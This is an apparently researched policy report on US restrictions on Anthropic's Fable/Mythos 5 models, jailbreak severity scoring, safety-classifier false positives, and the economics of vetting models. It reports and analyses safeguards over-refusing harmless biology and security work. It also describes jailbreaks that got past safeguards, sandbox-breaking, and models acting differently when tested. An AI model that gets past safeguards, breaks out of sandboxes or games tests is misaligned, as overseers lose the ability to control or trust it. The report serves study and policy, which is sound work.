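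The demand may also discourage candour. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, pointed out that Anthropic had been open with the government about what Mythos could do and had suffered for it. He expected other developers to become warier of discussing their weaknesses with officials.

### The models return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily in the days after the order. In a letter on June 26, Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 institutions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.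 The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

The version with fewer safeguards thus came back first. This order is understandable because the government could check each organisation on the list, whereas Fable 5 would be open to people it had not checked, and only the safeguards would limit their use of the underlying model.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), he cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the licence if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

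None of these commitments mentions a classifier, but Anthropic says it worked closely with the government to train one that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, and the company promised to reduce the extra false positives the classifier causes. This fix very likely helped end the restrictions, since Sacks had publicly asked for one, but officials have not explained how much weight they gave it.

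Anthropic's announcement gives a figure for how often the new classifier stops one technique, which is nearly every time, but not for how much false positives would rise. The increase could mean a few more interruptions a month for a programmer, or several a day. The classifier's success against one known technique is also little evidence of how well it would stop new ones.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If this paraphrase is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had led another part of the same department to restrict the model. On July 29, the research group FAR.AI published independent evidence in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its testers failed to reliably break the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under the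 same conditions in which they broke those of two other leading models for under $300 each. The results appeared four weeks after the new classifier, so they probably cannot settle whether the original safeguards would have held too.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic drafted its proposed severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

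| Measure | Question for the assessor | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far beyond existing tools does it take an attacker? | Nowhere, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | On how many distinct offensive tasks does it work? | Several vulnerabilities, one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and prompting skill does an attack still take? | Unclear from public accounts |
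| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | Hard if Amazon kept it confidential; easier if, as Moussouris holds, the prompts were ordinary defensive questions |

The assessor first checks whether a jailbreak gives any capability gain. If it gives none, the assessor stops there and rates it CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique rates CJS-0, so an official who disagreed would have to show that it could produce something other models can't. The assessor may set a rating above the calculated level, for instance when a narrow technique uncovers a serious new flaw in widely used software, but never below it.

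Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a reasonable way to judge a single jailbreak, but a regulator might worry that the baseline rises with every release, including open-weight models that nobody can recall, so the general danger could grow even while each new jailbreak scored low.

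On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS, the standard method for scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities. It grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four measures, so it may well have grown out of the same draft. A shared score would have made the June 12 argument between Amodei and the officials more precise, but it would not have settled what to do unless the government had also decided which level justifies a recall.

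The four measures also leave out how a repair affects harmless users. Anthropic proposed to match its response to a jailbreak's severity, and its own evidence puts Amazon's technique at the bottom of the scale. Yet while its most capable public model was off the market, Anthropic retrained a classifier to stop the technique and accepted more false positives in everyday programming. The broad safeguards at launch had not prevented the order against Fable 5, because the officials were concerned with the one request that got through. China's regulator could have weighed that concern against a limit on refusals, but in Washington, as far as the public record shows, only Anthropic had a reason to argue for blocking less.

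## Why do safeguards block harmless requests, and how far have the rates fallen?

Safeguards block harmless requests partly because some closely resemble harmful ones, and partly because developers choose to block doubtful cases. In December 2025, Anthropic's classifiers for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged about 1 request in 2,000 on ordinary traffic. Claude Fable 5 launched six months later with much broader classifiers, which interrupted up to 1 session in 20. Anthropic has reduced those interruptions several times since, but professional biologists, and security staff who test systems by attacking them, still can't use the model for much of their work.

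### From written rules to a blocked request

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers build such a classifier. They start with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to block and what to allow. Their rules for chemical weapons block requests about acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and allow questions about common medicines, household products and school chemistry. They found the allowed list essential for keeping refusals down, presumably because a classifier trained on few examples of harmless chemistry learns to flag the whole subject.

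Next, a language model without safety training writes example questions and answers for both lists. The researchers translate and reword these to get more examples, add attempts at evasion, and mix in many ordinary harmless requests. They then train classifiers on the labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful. One classifier scores the user's question, and another scores the answer while the main model is still writing it and can cut it off partway.

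The system blocks a request only when the classifier's score exceeds a set threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks in a test set while staying within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. They therefore partly chose the false-positive rate in advance, and a different limit would have produced a different rate from the same classifier.

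When a classifier fires on a Fable model in Anthropic's own apps, the app usually switches the conversation to an Opus model and notifies the user. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, and it may fall back again if it still contains the original request. A company that has built its own software on Fable 5 gets a refusal with a stated reason unless it has set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. The classifiers also scan files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger one.

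### Why most blocks are mistaken

Three measures describe how well a classifier works. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that it blocks, and the rest are misses. Precision is the share of blocked requests that were harmful. A classifier can do well on the first two and still have very low precision, because harmful requests are rare.

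Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of those.

| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 100,000 | About 5,000 |
| Blocks that are right | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 54 |

Cutting the false-positive rate to a twentieth spares about 95,000 people a day from being wrongly blocked, but nearly all the remaining blocks are still mistakes. For half of the blocks to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless request in 100,000. A single block is very weak evidence against the person who sent the request. If the service banned everyone it blocked, it would ban about 53 innocent people for each guilty one even at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, assuming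 one request per person.

Developers usually report the share of traffic a classifier refuses, without checking which refusals were right. On general traffic, this share is nearly the same as the false-positive rate, because few of the refusals are correct. In the right-hand column of the example, there are only 95 correct blocks alongside about 5,000 mistaken ones. Developers can't measure the detection rate from traffic, because they can't count the harmful requests they failed to notice. Researchers estimate it with test attacks instead, but real attackers may behave differently.

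### Moving the threshold or sorting better

A developer can always reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but more harmful requests then get through. A safety margin is in effect a threshold that the developer has deliberately set low, which catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Both classifiers in the table catch 95 harmful requests, so the better one can't simply be the worse one with a higher threshold. Its scores for harmless and harmful requests must overlap less. Only this kind of improvement lets a developer reduce both errors at once, and outsiders need to see the false-positive rate and the detection rate together to recognise it.

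Sharma and colleagues tuned their first prototype safeguard for robustness and invited outsiders to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours by the researchers' estimate, and none found a universal jailbreak. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was too much for a commercial product. The researchers then extended the list of allowed subjects, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. The improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic and blocked more of a sample of the recorded attacks than the prototype had. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement in robustness, because the attackers had been trying to beat the prototype.

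A third version covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With it, the model refused over 95% of attack attempts of kinds the classifiers hadn't been trained on, compared with 14% without classifiers. It also used 23.7% more computing. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate. Better sorting therefore tends to cost money, and a company with thin margins might well prefer a cheap classifier with a cautious threshold.

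The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), sorts requests well with only 3.5% of the extra computing that the previous generation needed. Its first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on signals that the main model produces anyway, which takes almost no computing to run. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier that reads the answer together with the question. The researchers ran the system in the background on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Only about 1 in 110 escalated requests would have ended in a block, so the first stage can be oversensitive without annoying many users.

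Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of systems suggests that false positives fell by about a third, from 0.073% of production requests in the previous generation to 0.05%. They also compare the 0.05% with an earlier 0.38%, a cut of nearly nine-tenths, but this is a less fair comparison. The 0.38% came from a sample of conversations and a classifier for chemical weapons alone, while the 0.05% counts individual requests and covers several kinds of weapon. Testers also found serious weaknesses only about a quarter as often per attempt. Since both kinds of error fell, the new system is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

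OpenAI also uses two stages in its biology safeguards. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first decides whether a request concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines the requests that do. OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published refusal rates on real traffic comparable to Anthropic's, so nearly everything known about these rates comes from one company's products. There is little basis for assuming that the other companies do better or worse.

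### Why the rate jumped with Fable 5

The 2025 and early 2026 classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, the company was no longer certain that blocking these was enough. In one test, the underlying model predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and it beat specialised software without specific training. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore extended the classifiers to most biology and chemistry, offensive cybersecurity in a broad sense, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and a narrow range of work on building frontier AI.

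The rate was higher at launch than in December because Anthropic had written a much broader rule, and even a classifier that follows a broad rule perfectly will block many harmless users. The increase therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had become worse at sorting requests. Anthropic later said that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

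The breadth of the rule also affects what counts as a mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version, describes false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". This report counts any blocked harmless request as a false positive, but Anthropic's definition excludes a virologist's legitimate question because Anthropic meant to block virology. A company using that definition could report very few false positives while blocking harmless requests from an entire profession.

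Most of Anthropic's published reductions avoid this ambiguity because they count all blocks, right or wrong.

| Release | Reported reduction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 biology update, August 2026 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 at launch |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, for some users | Apparently Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | About 55% fewer blocks: 60% fewer in cybersecurity, 40% fewer in biology | Fable 5.1 |

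For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. People asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework should see far fewer fallbacks. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no detection rate for either version in its announcement, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% drop came from better sorting and how much from a smaller safety margin.

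Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) again reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions when Fable 5.1 came out. This was probably the August improvement restated, because the system card describes 5.1 as having the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. If so, treating the two figures as separate cuts would wrongly suggest that biology blocks had fallen by 98% by September.

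The fall in cybersecurity blocks has a more mixed explanation. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, which on its own should have produced more blocks. But it also began allowing every user to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the kind of task that had led to the June suspension, so some blocks disappeared because the rules changed. That change may be sensible, but it makes the drop weak evidence that the classifier has become better at telling defenders from attackers.

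Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the figures for Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's early testing across its chatbot and two of its tools for longer tasks. The company says the safeguards are as robust as those on 5.1. If that is true, the figures show the clearest improvement since launch in sorting harmless requests from harmful ones. Combining the reductions would put biology blocks at about 9% of their launch level and cybersecurity blocks at about 16% for the users who gained most. These are rough estimates, since the announcements don't all count the same thing.

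The number of blocks can also fall because people who keep getting blocked take those questions to another model. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Nobody has published an estimate of the size of this effect, but a developer could measure it by running the old and new classifiers on the same stored requests.

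### What an average leaves out

Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% refers to sessions, which can be almost any length. The blogger cozypet points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a session in a chat window may be little more than one request, while an AI agent working for hours may make hundreds of calls in one session, any of which can trigger a classifier. At a false-positive rate of 0.05% per request, a chat of five requests has about a 0.25% chance of at least one mistaken block, and an agent's run of 300 calls has about a 14% chance, if each call carries the same independent risk. In practice, the calls in one run tend to concern the same subject, so many runs will probably have no mistaken blocks while others have one after another.

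Fable 5's launch figure is hard to compare with the earlier 0.05% because it counts a session once, however many blocks the session contains, while the earlier figure counts every request separately. The ratio between them therefore has no clear meaning. The two sets of rules also forbid different things.

The mix of users matters even more. Suppose biologists and security staff start 4% of all sessions, and the classifier interrupts every one of those along with 0.5% of everyone else's. The average comes to about 4.5%, comfortably within Anthropic's launch figure, although the model is useless to the specialists for their own work. Outside testers found something fairly close to this pattern. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their results from before the June suspension:

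- Artificial Analysis, which rates models on a broad mix of tasks, saw Fable 5 fall back on about 8% of them, mostly science questions.
- On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators reported refusals on about 35%.
- Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Vals AI also tested Fable on a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, and 56% when refusals counted as wrong answers.

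*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by an unnamed author, gives a more detailed breakdown from a small test. The author put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects, and the classifier blocked 43. It blocked all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered every question. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that the classifier blocks high-school biology more often than virology, but the gap between the life sciences and mathematics is far too large to be chance. The zero for computer security seems to conflict with the result from Vals AI. Perhaps the exam questions tested knowledge about security, while Vals AI had the model do security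 work.

The test predates the August update, which should have fixed the problem for most questions like the giraffe one. Other early complaints came from people using the model for work. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that security researchers found even simple code analysis blocked at launch. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, a less reliable source, lists a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation among those who reported fallbacks in Anthropic's coding tool.

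Two classifiers can have the same average refusal rate and still differ in how often they block a particular group of users. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their separate classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations each, but the probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests. A developer who looked only at general traffic would have missed a difference that scientists would have noticed. A useful report would therefore give the rate for each group of users and the number of requests it is based on.

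Professionals have gained much less than ordinary users from the reductions so far. The August update left virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked. On a support page that also covers Fable 5.2, Anthropic still does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. It also warns of high fallback rates even on routine cybersecurity tasks. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that many biology and cybersecurity queries go to less capable models.

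### How low can the rate go?

Some false positives come from poor sorting, which further training can fix. A question about giraffes, for example, shares only the subject of biology with weapons research. Training helps much less with requests that are harmless from one person and harmful from another. For example, researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work that isolated toxic components of snake venom.

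Security work has the same problem. A hired tester may break into a system with the owner's consent, and Anthropic says that context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation, separates this from the harmful kind. A classifier has only the text, where a criminal can claim the owner's consent just as a legitimate tester can.

This limits how accurate a safeguard can be when it reads only the text of a request. If 20 of the 100 harmful requests a day in the earlier example are word for word the same as 2,000 requests from honest professionals, even a perfect safeguard of this kind must give all 2,020 the same score. It can let them through, with 20 misses and no false positives, or block them, with no misses and 2,000 false positives. More training can't eliminate both kinds of error. Those 2,000 false positives would be only 0.02% of all traffic, a lower rate than any Anthropic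 has reported, but the professionals would have every one of these requests blocked.

Developers can lower the limit only by using information that isn't in the request. Sometimes the rest of the conversation helps, because a student's earlier questions look different from those of someone planning an attack. But Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so the most dangerous users' conversations may reveal the least. Developers can also loosen the safeguards for people whose identities they have verified, an approach known as trusted access.

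Anthropic also judges searches for vulnerabilities, as it does jailbreaks, by what an attacker could do without its model, so it can allow more of these searches as competitors improve, even if its classifier gets no better at inferring users' intentions. New model abilities lead to more blocking. Work with viral shells became a concern once a model was good at it, and the next model will probably raise concerns about other kinds of work. Less capable models need less protection, which may explain why *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports fewer cybersecurity fallbacks on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Opus 5 uses the same kind of two-stage screening as the 2026 research system.

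Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted the launch rate of about 5% because the practical alternative was to use Opus for everything, but he wanted Anthropic to lower it to 1% and then 0.1%. An average of 0.1% across all users may well be achievable, since most people never ask about exploits or toxins. The rate can't fall nearly as far for penetration testers while Anthropic knows only what they typed.

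## How often would the vetting of models itself be wrong?

Nobody can give an error rate for the vetting of frontier models, because officials have judged too few of them and seldom learn what a model they held back would have done. But if a bad release could do far more harm than a delay, a careful vetting body will hold back many models that are probably safe. Most of its decisions to hold back a model will then be mistaken, even if it reads the evidence perfectly.

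### When a hold is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss if a dangerous model is released, and D the benefit people lose while officials hold the model back. Releasing the model causes an expected loss of p × L, and holding it back causes a loss of D. Officials should therefore hold the model back when p is greater than D/L. If L is 1,000 and D is 20, measured in the same unit, the threshold is 2%.

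If 100 models each have a 3% chance of being dangerous, they are all over the threshold, so officials hold them all, and about 97 of those holds are mistaken. Officials are still right to hold them, because releasing all 100 would cause a loss of 3,000 on average, while holding them causes a loss of 2,000. Critics could truthfully complain that nearly every model the office delayed was harmless, but this would not be evidence that the office had done its job badly.

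The decision is very sensitive to L, which is also the number that people are least likely to agree on.

| Loss from a dangerous release (L) | Threshold when D is 20 | Decision when p is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | Release |
| 500 | 4% | Release |
| 1,000 | 2% | Hold |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Hold |

Two officials can accept the same test results, agree on the losses from delay and still reach opposite decisions. More testing won't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about p.

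D grows with the length of the hold. If a month costs 20, three months cost 60 and the threshold rises to 6%, so a short hold needs less evidence than a long one. L should include only the harm the hold prevents. If attackers could do three quarters of the damage with models already on the market, L falls from 1,000 to 250 and the threshold for a one-month hold rises to 8%. This is why it mattered so much in June whether other models could reproduce what Amazon got from Fable 5.

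### Why regulators wait longer than this

The rule assumes that officials must decide immediately, but they can often ask for more evidence. Researchers who study drug approval have worked out how this option changes officials' decisions.

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models approval as a decision about when to stop gathering evidence. The agency receives a series of trial results, each reflecting both the product's real danger and chance. It regards approval as irreversible, or at least hard to reverse, so waiting is valuable because later results may reveal a danger. The agency approves only when the benefit exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of waiting. A product whose benefits already outweigh its apparent dangers can therefore stay in review for some time. Waiting becomes less valuable as the agency learns more, but it learns more slowly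 when the results are noisy.

Some of this waiting is sensible. For example, an official with a 2% threshold who estimates a model at 1.5% might hold it for another week if a decisive test is about to finish. Waiting becomes a bias when the official is protecting the agency's reputation more than the public, because a reputation suffers mainly from errors people can see.

Critics of the FDA have collected examples of the pressure on it to delay approvals. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes Henry Miller, whose supervisor agreed that a drug was safe and effective but refused to sign off on it, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Miller contrasts this with the swine flu vaccine of 1976, which the FDA approved and which caused public outrage when it temporarily paralysed a small number of patients. According to an article from the Cato Institute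 (2016), a libertarian think tank, the media usually ignore it when the agency wrongly withholds a drug, and the manufacturer hesitates to complain for fear of antagonising the regulator.

Both kinds of error can do great harm. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, give the painkiller Vioxx as perhaps the most prominent example of a drug cleared by mistake. An FDA epidemiologist suggested that its use in place of similar drugs caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003. Their example of a mistaken hold is the late arrival in America of a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug. One critic estimated that the delay caused over 10,000 deaths a year. They caution that this estimate had no rigorous statistics behind it and that they know of no replication. Mistaken holds tend to leave only weak evidence like this, so they are easy to dismiss even when they may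 have caused a huge number of deaths.

The same imbalance probably applies to AI models that officials hold back before launch, since nobody has used them yet and the developer will need the same officials' goodwill next time. It applies less to recalls. People had used Fable 5 for three days when it was recalled, and within days more than 100 security specialists had signed a letter asking for its return.

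Regulators can also be slow to reverse a mistaken clearance. Carpenter (2006), in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, points out that the FDA office that approves a drug also has authority over it afterwards, and has the least reason to reopen its own decision. The agency also has less leverage over companies after approval. As of September 2004, companies had not started 68% of the 1,191 follow-up studies they had promised, and the FDA could do little about it short of suspending the drug. The US government restricted Fable 5 far faster than this, but no American office had formally approved the model, so none had an approval to defend, whereas an office created by a licensing law would.

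### Who pays for the evidence

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company as well as a regulator. The company pays for the tests and profits from approval whether the product is good or bad. The regulator pays nothing for the tests, gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see the results as they arrive and make the same estimate of the chance that the product is good.

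Henry and Ottaviani use the term "myopic cutoff" for the estimate at which the regulator would be indifferent between approving and rejecting if it had to choose immediately. This is another form of the hold-or-release rule. With a gain of 20 from a safe model and a loss of 1,000 from a dangerous one, the cutoff is a 98.04% chance that the model is safe. The matching threshold for danger is 1.96% rather than 2% because, in this version, holding a dangerous model causes no loss.

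How much testing gets done depends on what the regulator can demand:

- If the company can apply only once and the regulator must answer yes or no, the company tests until the estimate reaches the cutoff and then stops. If the results get bad enough, it gives up.
- If the regulator can keep sending the company back for more evidence, it sets a higher bar, since the tests cost it nothing. The company has further to go and gives up sooner, so more good products are lost.
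- If the regulator commits to a bar in advance, it chooses a lower one than it would otherwise insist on, because this keeps the company testing. Both sides do better than under open-ended demands.

But commitment does not always beat the single application. Commitment would eliminate both kinds of error if tests were free and delay did no harm. When tests are expensive or delay is harmful, Henry and Ottaviani find that society often does better by leaving more control with the company, because the regulator ignores the company's costs and benefits and so is too strict.

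The American review of frontier models looks most like the arrangement with open-ended demands. Officials have published no pass mark, and OpenAI described weeks of back and forth before GPT-5.6 was approved. China's fixed limits on refusals are closer to commitment. If the theoretical model applies here, announcing a standard would benefit American officials as well as developers. Officials could still keep the test questions secret, which they need to do anyway so that nobody trains a model on them. However, the theoretical model fits AI testing only loosely. Government institutes run many of the tests themselves and so bear part of the cost, and a developer that tires of testing is more likely to drop out of a voluntary review than to scrap its model.

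Henry and Ottaviani also assume that the company knows no more than the regulator. Carpenter and Ting drop that assumption. In their model, the regulator can deter the worst products but can't screen out those that fall just short of its standard. They also predict that when testing is short, bad approvals will be more common among companies that can test cheaply, which are usually the large ones, and that the pattern reverses when testing is long. Their data on FDA approvals support this. Frontier developers are large and their reviews take only weeks, so if anything, the prediction is a reason not to place more trust in a quick review when the applicant is well resourced.

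### An error rate that depends on the disease

Drug regulators fix one error rate in advance. In a conventional trial, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat found in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019) that the rate that minimises harm to patients depends on the disease. For pancreatic cancer it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the standard. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the standard was too lax.

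*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), the working paper behind the article, shows how such numbers are calculated. It scores each disease from 0 to 1 by the death and disability it causes among people who have it, and scores the side effects of medical treatment at 0.07. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, so denying a patient a drug that works counts as about ten times worse than giving one that doesn't. The paper then assumes that half of all candidate drugs work and finds the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm, including harm to patients in the trial itself.

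| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

On these assumptions, roughly 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed would be useless. Accepting that rate is still the less harmful policy for patients with no other treatment.

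A vetting body for AI could apply the same reasoning and set a different pass mark for each danger, tolerating much more error about whether a model helps with petty fraud than about whether it helps with a pathogen. But it would have nothing like the disease statistics that supply the weights here. Even the drug regulator, the FDA, has moved slowly. It has drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence, but *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog, notes with some disappointment that the first approach the guidance proposes still calibrates trials to the conventional error rate.

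### Can AI tests supply p?

Even if officials agreed on L and D, they would still need p, which is much harder to estimate for a model than for a drug because nobody has a full list of the harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare testers' attacks on models to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

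Pooling data is also harder for models than for drugs, because a result for one version of a model may not hold for another. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, but a developer may change a model's safeguards between tests, as OpenAI did during SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, and customers build the finished model into tools that give it new capabilities.

Even a good test usually measures only one part of p. For a model to do harm, it must have a dangerous ability, and someone must get past its safeguards, want to use that ability, and succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two Astra models could break into a simulated company network, which leaves little doubt that they have the ability. But the institute had switched the safeguards off, so the result doesn't provide an estimate of the other parts of p.

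Testers may miss a dangerous ability because they didn't try hard enough to elicit it. Suppose officials start with a 10% chance that a model has such an ability, and that testers would find it half the time if it were there. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%, still well above a 2% threshold. To get below 2%, testers would have to be able to find the ability about 82% of the time, and nobody knows how to measure that for an ability no one has seen. Testing safeguards poses a similar problem. Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards after others had spent thousands of hours testing them. The earlier testers had mainly reported on universal jailbreaks and Amazon's was narrow, so their reports weren't exactly wrong, but they didn't rule out narrow jailbreaks.

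**Models that recognise tests.** Carpenter and Ezell also warn that training may teach an advanced model to behave well when it is being tested and differently in use. Running more trials doesn't reduce this error, because it biases every trial in the same direction. Testers can make the test look more like ordinary use. They can also examine the model's internal workings, though in 2024 Carpenter and Ezell considered it an open question whether this could reveal much about large models.

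**Small studies of people.** An uplift study gives one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary tools, then compares how many in each group complete a dangerous task or a harmless stand-in for one. This comes closer to measuring real danger than a quiz does, but it requires many volunteers. If 10% succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, the model has doubled the success rate, but a study needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 in each group, the chance is about one in seven at best, so a finding of "no significant uplift" from a study that small is almost no evidence that the model is safe. The drug trials in the table above have over 1,000 patients in each group.

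Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and every one fails. If 1 attempt in 100 would work on average, all 300 would still fail about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore rules out only success rates above about 1%. (This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.) An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the limit to 0.01%, testers need about 30,000 independent attempts, all of which fail. If the 300 attempts were really 10 ideas reworded 30 times each, the limit could be as high as 26%.

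A deadline can push officials towards mistaken clearances, even when fear for their reputation pushes them towards mistaken holds. The June order gives the US government up to 30 days with a model, and SecureBio's assessment of biological risks alone took 18. The developer may lawfully release the model when time runs out, which also makes mistaken clearances more likely. Longer deadlines than these seem to have hurt the quality of drug decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) studied the FDA's review deadlines, which are six months for priority drugs and ten for most others. Approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved then later had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. The evidence is observational, but it is plausible that the deadlines were responsible, because everyone notices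 a missed deadline at once, while the harm from a hasty approval appears years later, if at all.

### When a rough test beats none

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, takes problems like these as a reason not to vet models at all. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, he argues that a language model's risks, unlike a drug's, aren't bounded and measurable. He doubts that a government could certify a model as safe when developers can't even eliminate their own models' false statements, and he thinks a certificate would give "at most a false sense of security". He would rely instead on developers' own caution and on lawsuits after harm occurs.

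Lyons is right about certificates of safety, but he also concedes that vetting can reduce some risks, which is all the hold-or-release rule requires. A test is useful if it separates dangerous models from safe ones well enough to change some decisions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that L is 1,000 and D is 20, as before.

| Policy | Mistaken clearances | Mistaken holds | Total cost |
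|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 30 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Hold everything | 0 | 970 | 20,000 |
| Use a fair test (flags 80% of dangerous models, 10% of safe ones) | 6 | 97 | 8,420 |
| Use a poor test (flags 50% of dangerous models, 20% of safe ones) | 15 | 194 | 19,180 |

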